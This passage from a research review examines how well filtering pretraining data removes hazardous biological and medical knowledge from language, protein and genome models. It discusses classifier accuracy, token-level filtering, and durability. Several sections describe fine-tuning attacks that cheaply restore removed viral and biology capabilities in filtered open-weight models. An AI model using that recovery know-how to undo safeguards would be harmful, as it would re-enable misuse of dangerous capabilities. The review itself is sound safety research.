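The researchers then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of documents. Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent (each ±0.4 points). Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the margin over chance shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on harmless tests did not drop significantly.

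This effect is real but smaller than a developer might expect from an F1 of 0.94. The remaining 5.8 points may come from harmful documents the classifier missed or from ordinary science that lets a model work out some of the answers, and the experiment can't separate the two. A better classifier for harmful text wouldn't remove any points that come from ordinary science.

Adding name matching, so that either method could flag a document, brought no consistent improvement. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step removed the filter's benefit. The resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than the model trained on unfiltered data, even though the prompted classifier had scored highest in the test. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. They also suspect that harm is too nuanced to define in a prompt,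 whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from labelled examples. The slight increase could be chance, but chance doesn't easily explain why an apparently accurate filter had no benefit.

The synthetic documents were easy to sort because each answered a question from one of two exams, and versions of a single model wrote them all. A classifier only had to recognise which exam the question came from. A real corpus contains news reports that mention a hazard in passing, long papers with one relevant paragraph, garbled tables and forum arguments. How well a filter works depends on how it handles such borderline documents, and a difference of 0.02 in F1 on clear cases is little evidence of that. The test set of O'Brien and colleagues has a milder form of the same weakness. About two thirds of its relevant documents were scientific papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams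 and articles to add variety.

Chen and colleagues also read samples of the real documents that their classifier had flagged, and found that these documents matched the content they wanted to remove. This checks precision, but checking recall requires reading documents that the classifier did not flag, which is slow when the target is rare. If a reader finds nothing relevant in 3,000 randomly chosen documents that passed a filter, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. That rate would amount to about 375,000 documents in the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered. To rule out a rate above 0.01 per cent, a reader would have to find nothing relevant in about 30,000 documents.

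### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard each document whole, but relevant material is often scattered among other text. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23 per cent of the documents in their web corpus contained no medical tokens, while in 37 per cent more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing the flagged documents would still leave medical sentences scattered through the other 82 per cent.

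They therefore tried filtering individual tokens in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read medical tokens as context but never trains it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. In a biography, the sentences about a heart operation would disappear and the rest would remain.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They varied the share of tokens filtered from 3 to 50 per cent in the 521-million-parameter models. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering did.

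To compare models of different sizes, they calculated a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. When developers increase training data in proportion to model size, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so a 7,000-fold difference in compute corresponds to an 84-fold difference in size. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters would, and the document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million. Since the smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extrapolating from the measured trend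 and is less certain than the 30-fold figure.

Loss may overstate the effectiveness of a method that acts directly on the loss, so the researchers also tested what the largest models could do. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance. On common health questions, an automatic judge rated the token-filtered models' answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Document filtering reduced correct answers by less. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model answered that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 4°C.

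Glarou and Jaggi later compared token and document filtering in models with about a billion parameters, with each method filtering 20 per cent of tokens. Token filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 3.04, compared with 1.27 for document filtering. The loss on biology answers rose by 1.01 and 0.44 respectively. The medical increase was about three times the biology increase with both methods, so on this measure token filtering was much stronger but hardly more selective. The comparison is crude, because a document filter that removed enough text to raise the medical loss as much might have harmed biology much more.

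### How to label a token

Experts can label documents, but nobody has a large supply of text with every medical word marked by experts. Rathi and Radford produced such labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They applied it to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One language model described what each feature responded to, and another used the description to classify the feature as medical or not. They discarded features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600 medical ones.

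A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four or more standard deviations above the average. Requiring two features was meant to exclude words, such as biochemistry terms, that activate only a broad health-related feature. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature at all, and this step repeated until no more tokens were added. In "insert the catheter", for example, "catheter" might qualify by itself, and the label could then spread to the other two words.

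Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so these labels served only to train a smaller classifier. It combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, so it can use the context on both sides of a token. With only 61 million parameters in each model, it reached an F1 of 0.88 on web documents, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model about three times the size of the two combined. The final version, with 224 million parameters in each model, reached 0.89. Running the classifier on only the later part of the training data would save some compute, but filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40 per cent of the way through training.

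When every classifier in this experiment flagged exactly 20 per cent of tokens, those with higher test scores generally suppressed medicine with less harm to other subjects. This differs from Chen and colleagues' result, and a likely reason is that Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on documents from the corpus they intended to filter.

### When the labels are wrong

The final token classifier still disagreed with the labels on 11 per cent of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford reversed a random share s of its decisions. A decision ends up correct if it was correct and stayed the same, or if it was wrong and the reversal put it right. For a classifier with accuracy a, the new error rate is therefore

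error = 1 − a(1 − s) − s(1 − a)

For a classifier with accuracy a = 0.89, reversing one decision in ten at random raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 per cent. The compute slowdown fell steeply with the first additional errors and then levelled off. Improving a good classifier may therefore increase the slowdown more than improving a poor one.

Random reversals model real mistakes imperfectly, because they leave a little of every medical subject in the data. A real classifier's errors cluster, so it might remove almost all of cardiology but leave most of dermatology, and still have the same overall error rate as a classifier that misses some of each. When the subject is hazardous, it matters a great deal which parts remain in the data.

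A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it flags nearly everything relevant, along with much that isn't. Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medical text, reason that this removes almost all of the medicine but only part of everything else, and that a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. If a filter leaves 1 per cent of the medical text and 60 per cent of the biology, the model still has plenty of biology to learn from. They wanted models that were poor at medicine and good at everything else. In their tests, with models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filters came closer to that goal as the models grew. At any given size, though, these filters lowered general performance as well as medical performance.

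Lowering the threshold works only if the classifier scores the hazardous text higher than most of the text worth keeping. If an important part of the hazardous biology scores about the same as medical text, a threshold low enough to remove one also removes the other. The developer must also be able to give up a lot of good text and pay to train a larger model to compensate.

### Recognising a subject is not the same as removing an ability

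All these accuracy figures measure how well a classifier recognises a subject. Rathi and Radford stress that this is only a proxy for what improves the capability, and that a filter would ideally remove exactly the tokens that improve the dangerous capability. A medical classifier misses influential text that contains no medical knowledge, and it may also flag medical text that does little for medical ability. A recall of 99 per cent for medical text therefore doesn't mean that the filter caught 99 per cent of what teaches a model medicine.

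The substitute worked well for medicine, since removing medical text destroyed most of the measured medical ability. But medical exams largely test facts. A capability that depends more on practice in intermediate steps, as parity does, could be much harder to remove this way.

How the subject is defined also matters. Rathi and Radford based their definition mostly on the topics in the medical exams they used for testing. It includes human physiology and virology but excludes psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. This keeps the experiment clean, but the exams provide little evidence about abilities that the definition leaves out. Glarou and Jaggi gave veterinary medicine its own category and kept it out of the medical label, so their classifier could achieve its 99 per cent recall while leaving every veterinary textbook in the corpus.

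### Could a larger model learn from what slips through?

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford worry that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the classifier missed. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters, well above the size of their largest model.

The compute slowdown is also a relative measure, comparing a filtered model with unfiltered ones. Filtered models improved on medical text as they got larger, but more slowly than unfiltered models did. A large filtered model can therefore know more medicine than a small filtered one even though its slowdown is greater.

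*Beyond Data Filtering* is mainly about a way to confine unwanted knowledge to parameters that a developer can later delete, but it also tests what happens when a filter misses documents. The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the material to be filtered out. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. One per cent of the Spanish text was still about 7 million tokens, so a low miss rate left the model with plenty to learn from.

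They also argue that larger models need more accurate classifiers. Their evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If ordinary learning works in the same way, a developer can tolerate only a fixed number of missed documents, but a classifier with constant recall misses more as the corpus grows. At the rates given at the start of this section, a classifier would miss about 3 million documents in a corpus of 4 billion. The analogy is uncertain because an attacker designs each document to teach one simple behaviour, while a stray article about a difficult subject may teach a model very little.

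*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that large models can learn from data that small models learn almost nothing from. The researchers invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with five facts such as a birthplace and an employer, and mixed them into web text at a fixed share. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on the mixture. The small models remembered almost none of the facts. Above a certain size, accuracy rose abruptly to more than 60 per cent, and that size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the data. Training the small models for longer barely helped. When a fifth of the data consisted of biographies, a model with 70 million parameters still remembered almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

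Gu and colleagues attribute this to models' limited capacity. Training lowers the average loss, so a small model uses its capacity for common patterns in web text, because learning those lowers the loss most. Only a larger model has capacity left for rare facts. They found similar jumps when they increased the share of biographies in the training data of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and when the rare material was a simple calculation instead of facts.

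A developer who tests a filter on small models might therefore see no sign of the missed material, then train a large model that learns it. However, the results don't show that a large model would learn from as little as the 0.08 per cent estimated for the keyword filter, because the biographies in these experiments made up at least a tenth of the data, more than a hundred times that share, and the models saw each one many times.

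These results do suggest which missed documents matter most. When the models were trained on a random subset of the biographies that made up the same share of the training data as the full set, each fact appeared more often and the models memorised more facts. A hundred missed documents that repeat one crucial fact are therefore likely to be worse than a hundred that each contain a different one. A classifier tends to miss similar documents, so the ones it misses may well repeat the same facts.

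Rathi and Radford expect filtering to be of some use even if large models can learn from the examples it leaves in. A model that knows little about a subject would have to reason about it at length, giving a separate safety classifier more text from which to detect a dangerous request. This helps only while the developer controls the system and can read the reasoning.

### Who can label data for the most capable models?

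Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify documents and features for models with at most 1.8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than Sonnet 4. A company training the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to label its data. It could use its previous model or ask experts to label a sample, but it is an open question how capable a labeller has to be relative to the model being trained.

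Two of their experiments are mildly encouraging. In one, token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels filtered only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. In the other, the researchers used a classifier built on a 13-million-parameter language model to label new text, then trained a much larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the small one at classifying tokens, but consistently less accurate at classifying whole documents.

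However, the small classifier was trained on labels from much stronger models, so it was applying a good definition of medicine, though imperfectly. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the original labeller misunderstands the subject, which is the greater danger with knowledge that only a few specialists have.

How much a labeller needs to know also depends on the question it has to answer. To recognise that an article is about transport through cell membranes, it needs the vocabulary of a biology student, which inexpensive language models already have. To judge whether the article would help a more capable model devise a treatment, it needs some idea of how that model would reason. A labeller with a detailed list of prerequisites doesn't have to judge how useful the article would be to that model.

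## Does a model trained without the listed material lack the capability?

A classifier's accuracy shows which documents filtering removed, but a model may still learn the subject from those that remain. To test this, researchers compare a model trained on the filtered data with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues did this with language models, filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon. Maiwald and colleagues did it with models trained on protein sequences. In both experiments, filtering removed much of the measured ability, but the two teams reached very different conclusions about how well the loss would last.

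### Language models trained without the listed biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion were used for annealing, a final stage of pretraining on better text. Half of these also came from web pages, and the rest came mostly from scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and tasks with worked answers. The researchers included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would do reasonably well on the biology questions of the WMDP exam. Otherwise, they couldn't have seen whether filtering removed that knowledge. They trained only until the unfiltered model answered about half of the questions correctly.

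Both filters used the 6,178 keywords from the research papers behind the exam. The strong filter discarded every document the keywords caught. The weak filter did the same in the first phase, but in the annealing phase a small classifier rechecked the documents the keywords caught, so the weak filter removed 4.96 per cent of documents instead of 9.36. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. Running both the keyword search and the classifier on the whole corpus would have added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

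The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25 per cent in each of the first four rows.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 biology questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The remaining 868 questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| 1,076 questions with the options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
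| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filters barely affected scores on the general tests, which cover school and university subjects, everyday physical reasoning and following a passage of text. The biology results are harder to interpret, because the strong filter removed a little under half of the model's margin over guessing on the full exam but all of that margin when the answer options were hidden.

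### What the exam can and can't detect

Always picking the longest option, without reading the question, scores 46 per cent on the original exam. That is close to the unfiltered model's 52.8 per cent, so a model could do fairly well by using patterns in how the options are written. To find questions that can be answered from the options alone, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger language models only the four options. The three models scored between 50 and 55 per cent, and the researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three answered correctly.

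Removing the 405 questions made the exam stricter, but the sorting was imperfect. A question stayed in if even one of the three models got it wrong, so some of the remaining 868 are probably guessable too. Some of the 405 may also test real knowledge, because a model that knows the subject can sometimes recognise the one true statement among four. The strong filter lowered accuracy on the 405 by 24 points, which suggests that answering them takes more than noticing which options are long.

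In their other approach, the researchers hid the options. The model receives only the question, and a program calculates the model's loss on each of the four answers. The answer with the lowest loss counts as the model's choice. The program averages the loss over tokens, so long answers aren't penalized for their length. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

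On this test the filtered models did no better, or hardly better, than guessing. But the unfiltered model scored only 36.3 per cent, just 11 points above guessing. A model may also be able to pick the right answer from four options without assigning the highest probability to its exact wording. The filtered models kept about half of their margin on the 868 questions, but the scores can't show how much of that half came from leftover guesswork, documents the filter missed, or ordinary biology that rules out some of the wrong answers.

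O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored low because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on almost 100,000 more questions, after removing any that contained the keywords. Both models improved by about 2 points on the stricter exam, but the gap between them stayed at roughly 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

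A failed experiment raises more doubt about what the scores measure. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by also training the filtered models on documents full of false biology, which they expected to confuse the models further. This often raised the models' scores instead. False statements can't teach a model the right answers, and the researchers suspect that the documents' biology vocabulary made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. If they are right, a gain of a few points on this kind of exam doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned anything dangerous.

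Even with better questions, the exam would cover only what the experts listed. A model that can only guess at questions about human doses might still work out a treatment for a sick person from what it learned in veterinary textbooks.

A tester has to have the model do the task itself to detect an ability that it reaches through unlisted knowledge. For medicine, that would mean asking for treatment plans and having doctors judge them. O'Brien and colleagues didn't run a test like this for biology. They had not trained their models to act as assistants, and they note that a real biological capability may also require handling images and using tools, which a written exam doesn't test.

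The models were also weak for their size. The unfiltered model scored 52.8 per cent on the full exam, while six published models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 61 and 72 per cent. A model that learns more general science from the same corpus has more knowledge to reason from when a particular fact is missing, so filtering might reduce a stronger model's capability less.

These limits matter because the result has been described more strongly than the evidence supports. In the experiment, a modest model lost a large part of its knowledge of less sensitive facts that stand in for the dangerous ones, and nobody tested the dangerous capabilities. Yet in the announcement by the University of Oxford (2025), the study's co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts to train it further.

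### Training the removed subject back in

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether further training could restore what the filter removed. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on an unwanted subject. They trained the models on the papers behind the exam for about 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer, but they report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance over the whole run.

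Filtering also held up when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless text from ordinary encyclopaedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not improve, because a filtered model has much less hidden ability for fine-tuning to uncover.

An attack of 10,000 steps is long by the standards of earlier research, but it is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run takes about 10 hours on a single advanced chip and costs about $50. They treat the result as evidence that up to 10,000 steps will recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as the length of attack that their models resisted. The $50 is therefore best understood as the cost of an attempt that has not been shown to achieve full recovery.

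O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more, but they think attackers will be short of good training text. Based on the cost of the WMDP exam and its datasets, they suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. This is possible, but the WMDP budget also paid for writing and checking thousands of exam questions in three fields, which an attacker wouldn't need. O'Brien and colleagues also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

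An attacker can also skip the training and put the missing knowledge in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, then asked the questions with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models used the summaries well, because reading a passage is a general skill that filtering doesn't remove. Circuit breaking impaired this skill for the unwanted subject, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one of them. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

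How much this weakness matters depends on who has the passage. O'Brien and colleagues remark, about models with search tools, that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model. A novice, though, may well need the explanation more than the text. A company that runs its model on its own servers could make use of the weakness by keeping the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for users the company trusts.

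Filtering doesn't give this kind of resistance against every unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also examined two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, which had removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data of one of them. Fine-tuning made the filtered model comply with harmful requests almost as easily as the unfiltered one, and examples of compliance in the prompt worked even better on it. The researchers conjecture that filtering is durable when a behaviour requires precise facts found in few documents. Rudeness and willingness to comply don't require such facts. If that is right, filtering may be less durable for prerequisites that are general skills, such as breaking a problem into steps, than for virology knowledge, though no experiment has tested this.

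### Protein models trained without viruses

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters. Researchers use such models to design medicines and enzymes, and usually publish the weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 49.5 million sequences. They used four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did.

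| What the filter removes | Sequences | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Viral families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Viral families that infect animals, plants or fungi | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The researchers tested three abilities. The first was filling in hidden letters, measured by the loss. The second was predicting the effects of mutations. The model ranked mutated versions of each protein, and the researchers calculated the correlation between its ranking and the ranking from other scientists' laboratory measurements. The third was predicting which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

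Removing all viruses from the training data made the models worse at filling in missing amino acids in viral proteins, while their loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008 at any model size. Mutation predictions for viral proteins got significantly worse only in the two largest models, where the average correlation fell by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. Predictions of which parts of a protein touch got worse by 2.8 percentage points at 3 billion parameters.

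Filtering has a larger effect on larger models because filtered models gain less on the filtered subject as they grow. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. On other proteins, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.232 and 0.231. Rathi and Radford had found the same trend with medicine, so it now appears in two quite different kinds of model. This trend is good news for developers of large models, although the filtered models still improved on viruses as they grew.

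Filtering affected some viral families much more than others, which the averages don't show. Retroviruses accounted for about 78 per cent of the increase in loss on viral proteins in the largest model. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation predictions had become worse. The unfiltered models happened to perform best on retroviruses, so their performance had the most room to fall there. A developer who reports only the average could therefore believe that a filter works on viruses for which it has changed very little.

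In the 650-million-parameter model, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Removing only some viral families hurt performance mainly on those families. This supports proposals to restrict data on particular groups of viruses, because a model apparently can't learn one family well from the others.

In one experiment, however, unlisted data restored part of the performance lost to filtering. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which none of their filters would have removed. Its average correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. On a further 16 sets of viral measurements, chosen because they didn't resemble the training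 data, fine-tuning closed 33 per cent of the gap. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. But what a user can do with a model depends on how good its predictions are, and the unlisted data made the filtered model's predictions noticeably better.

### What it cost to restore the viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues next fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences excluded from the original training data. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size, and every model did so in average performance. The largest needed $47 to $79 of computing to recover at filling in missing letters in sequences and, at the prices they used, less than $25 to recover at predicting the effects of mutations. On a few individual sets of mutation measurements, performance remained below the unfiltered model's.

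After the researchers trained the recovered and unfiltered models on the same laboratory measurements, the two were almost equally good at predicting viral mutations, so the recovery wasn't superficial. Recovery slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved performance on viral ones.

Larger models take more compute to restore because each training step requires more and, although they learned faster per step, filtering had left them further behind. Matching the unfiltered model took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) at 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. The paper suggests that the compute required could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If the trend between these two sizes continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested would cost between about $1,000 and $17,000.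 This projection is weak because it relies on only two model sizes, but even the upper figure would stop only an attacker with very little money.

The estimates leave out the work of finding and preparing the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues consider this reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, using an architecture that performs comparatively poorly on viral proteins even without filtering. They say no benchmark yet links changes in these scores to changes in biological risk. The AI Security Institute, where several of them work, describes filtering for such models as effective and selective but not necessarily durable.

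### Genome models whose developers left viruses out

Some developers had already relied on this safeguard in released models. ESM3-open, another protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and its developers reported much worse mutation predictions for viruses and little change elsewhere. Evo 2 learns from DNA instead of proteins, and its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi).

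Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. The fine-tuned model predicted the sequences of other such viruses better than both the original model and a version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, so the improvement came from the kind of virus and not just from extra training. When tested on the virus that causes Covid-19, which was not in the fine-tuning data, it ranked a variant that escapes immunity above one that doesn't about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers therefore claim only that fine-tuning can restore such abilities "to some degree".

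In a second test, described in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on relatives of a withheld virus. According to Wei, Siegel and Henderson in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, after 50 steps the model could predict sequences of the withheld type about as well as harmless sequences of a kind it had trained on. Those steps took less than an hour on one chip.

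They also tried a linear probe, a simple formula that learns to predict a property from a model's internal activity without changing the model. The probe predicted the effects of viral mutations from the original Evo 2 about as well as from a protein model trained on unfiltered data. They conclude that some of the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone".

The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. Its unfiltered model, ESM-2, was a different kind of model. Maiwald and colleagues, who chose the same model family for their own work, note that it does relatively poorly on viruses, so matching ESM-2 is a low bar. Part of the probe's success may also come from the labelled examples it was trained on, combined with general features of DNA that any genome model would learn. The correlation was only about 0.2, which Wei and colleagues call far too low for reliable misuse.

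Neither team could measure how much of the lost ability had returned, because nobody has trained an Evo 2 on the full data. The experiment by Maiwald and colleagues gives better evidence about recovery because it included an unfiltered model at every size for comparison, although its models are smaller and process proteins rather than genomes. The genome results do show that modest further training can restore some of the ability that filtering removed from a widely available model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a report from an AI policy research organisation, concludes that leaving data out slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. It also warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards, so the skill needed for fine-tuning may protect these models less than it once did.

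### Why the language models seemed more durable

The two teams' conclusions differ partly because they mean different things by "durable". O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards and found that it lasted more than ten times as long. Maiwald and colleagues compared the cost of recovery with what an attacker could afford and found that cost trivial. The attacks in the two experiments cost similar amounts. The filtered language models reportedly resisted one that cost about $50, while one that cost at most $79 fully restored the largest protein model.

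The amount of recovery data also differed. The largest protein model needed roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to match its unfiltered counterpart at filling in missing amino acids, whereas the language models received only 305 million and might also have recovered with more training. The comparison is loose because a protein model's token is a single amino acid and a language model's is a piece of a word. The amount of data also can't fully explain the difference in recovery, because the protein model's mutation predictions recovered after roughly 260 to 390 million tokens.

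Other explanations are conjecture for now. One is that a protein model's training is closer to its test than a language model's is. Fine-tuning a protein model on viral sequences directly improves its predictions of letters in such sequences, and the mutation test uses those same predictions. A language model has to learn a fact from a paper and then produce it in answer to a question worded quite differently. Repetition may also matter, since a family of viruses shows the same patterns in thousands of sequences, while the answer to an exam question may appear in only one or two of the papers. Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies suggest that models are slow to learn facts that appear so rarely.

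Another possible explanation is the breadth of the removed set. The protein models got back every viral sequence that the filter for all viruses had removed. The strong text filter removed some 34 million web documents, but fine-tuning supplied only 24,453 papers. Much of the missing text was ordinary biology that the keywords had caught by mistake, and a model without it may find specialist papers harder to learn from. If so, some of the filter's durability came from its low precision. The protein results give this explanation little support, because models trained under the broadest filter recovered even though nearly 2 million similar proteins from other organisms were never restored.

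Researchers could tell these explanations apart by continuing to train the filtered language models until they match the unfiltered one, and by varying how much of the removed text they return. Without these experiments, the 10,000 steps give a minimum for one dataset and one set of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues expect that other attacks could draw out more.

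## How much benign ability is lost along with it?

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models that resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, but their filter also discarded millions of harmless documents, so the models lost some harmless knowledge along with the hazardous biology. Even so, the models' general test scores barely changed, and Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on harmless tests after filtering out information about weapons. But both teams targeted material close to the hazard. A developer who also removes the ordinary science that this material builds on should expect to lose more benign ability.

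### Why the loss grows with each step back

A dosing table for metformin has few uses beyond treating diabetes. Understanding the table requires knowing how the kidneys clear drugs from the blood, which vets and toxicologists also need to know. Understanding that process requires knowing how dissolved substances move across membranes, which matters to plant biologists and to engineers who design water filters. That in turn requires understanding concentration and diffusion, which every chemistry student learns.

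Suppose each piece of knowledge supports five more specialised ones. A piece three steps back from the target capability then supports 5³, or 125, final skills, and 124 of them are not the target. The real number is smaller because many skills share the same foundations, but knowledge further back still supports more skills other than the target.

Filtering more general knowledge also means removing more text. A dosing table appears in a limited set of documents, while diffusion comes up in textbooks, homework forums, cookery articles and patents. To keep a model from learning about diffusion, a developer would have to remove all of those documents, along with everything else in them.

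Redundancy in the training data reduces this loss. A filter that removes half of all documents on diffusion may reduce the model's benign ability very little, but only because the model still learns about diffusion from the rest.

### Loss from errors and loss from overlap

Some of the loss comes from harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake, and the rest comes from documents it correctly removes. A developer could separate the two by training three models: one on all the data, one on the filtered data, and one on the filtered data with the wrongly removed documents put back. Suppose they score 65, 57 and 62 per cent on a biology test. The filter's mistakes would then account for five of the eight points lost, and the other three would be lost even with a perfect classifier.

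Token filtering can recover part of those three points, but some sentences have two uses that no classifier can separate. For example, "The kidneys excrete metformin unchanged" is useful both for setting a dose and for understanding kidneys.

Rathi and Radford found that developers can still align token-filtered models on the removed subject, so a model seems able to learn how to behave when users ask about a subject it is ignorant of.

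### Removing biology, and removing its neighbours too

*Beyond Data Filtering* directly compares filtering out a short list of topics with filtering out a longer one. The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own classifier to assign each article to a topic. One filter removed only the biology articles, which made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. A stricter filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, which were likely to contain more biology. The researchers trained all the models for the same number of steps, so other articles replaced the removed ones.

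The researchers converted each model's loss into a compute penalty:

penalty = 1 − (compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss / compute used for the full unfiltered run)

A 95 per cent penalty means an unfiltered model would have predicted the text equally well with a twentieth of the compute. A negative penalty means the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Articles used for testing | Biology removed | Biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science removed |
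|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% |

The longer list barely improved the removal of biology and greatly damaged the neighbouring subjects. It also made the removal only slightly more durable. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to restore biology, the model trained without biology articles caught up with the unfiltered one after 85 million tokens of biology, and the strictly filtered model did so after 92 million.

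The 7 per cent penalty is evidence of overlap, since the narrower filter kept the articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. The researchers attribute it to biology being useful for related subjects. Classifier errors may also contribute, because each article received only one topic, and an article about both a disease and the microbe that causes it could have been labelled biology and removed.

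In the last row, both filtered models did better on history and culture than the unfiltered one because they had trained on more text on those subjects. A developer who tested only general knowledge would miss the collateral loss and conclude that the stricter filter was an improvement.

These models were small and were tested only on how well they predicted text. A more capable model might work out much more biology from chemistry and medicine. If so, the longer list would achieve more than it did here, but it would still reduce the model's ability in chemistry and medicine.

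### Does a useful filter cost too much science?

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons in a post on X that other researchers were discussing by February 2026. He granted that a model's lack of this knowledge would protect against jailbreaks and stolen weights. But Anthropic had found that removing only information directly related to these weapons had a fairly small effect on the model's abilities in those fields.

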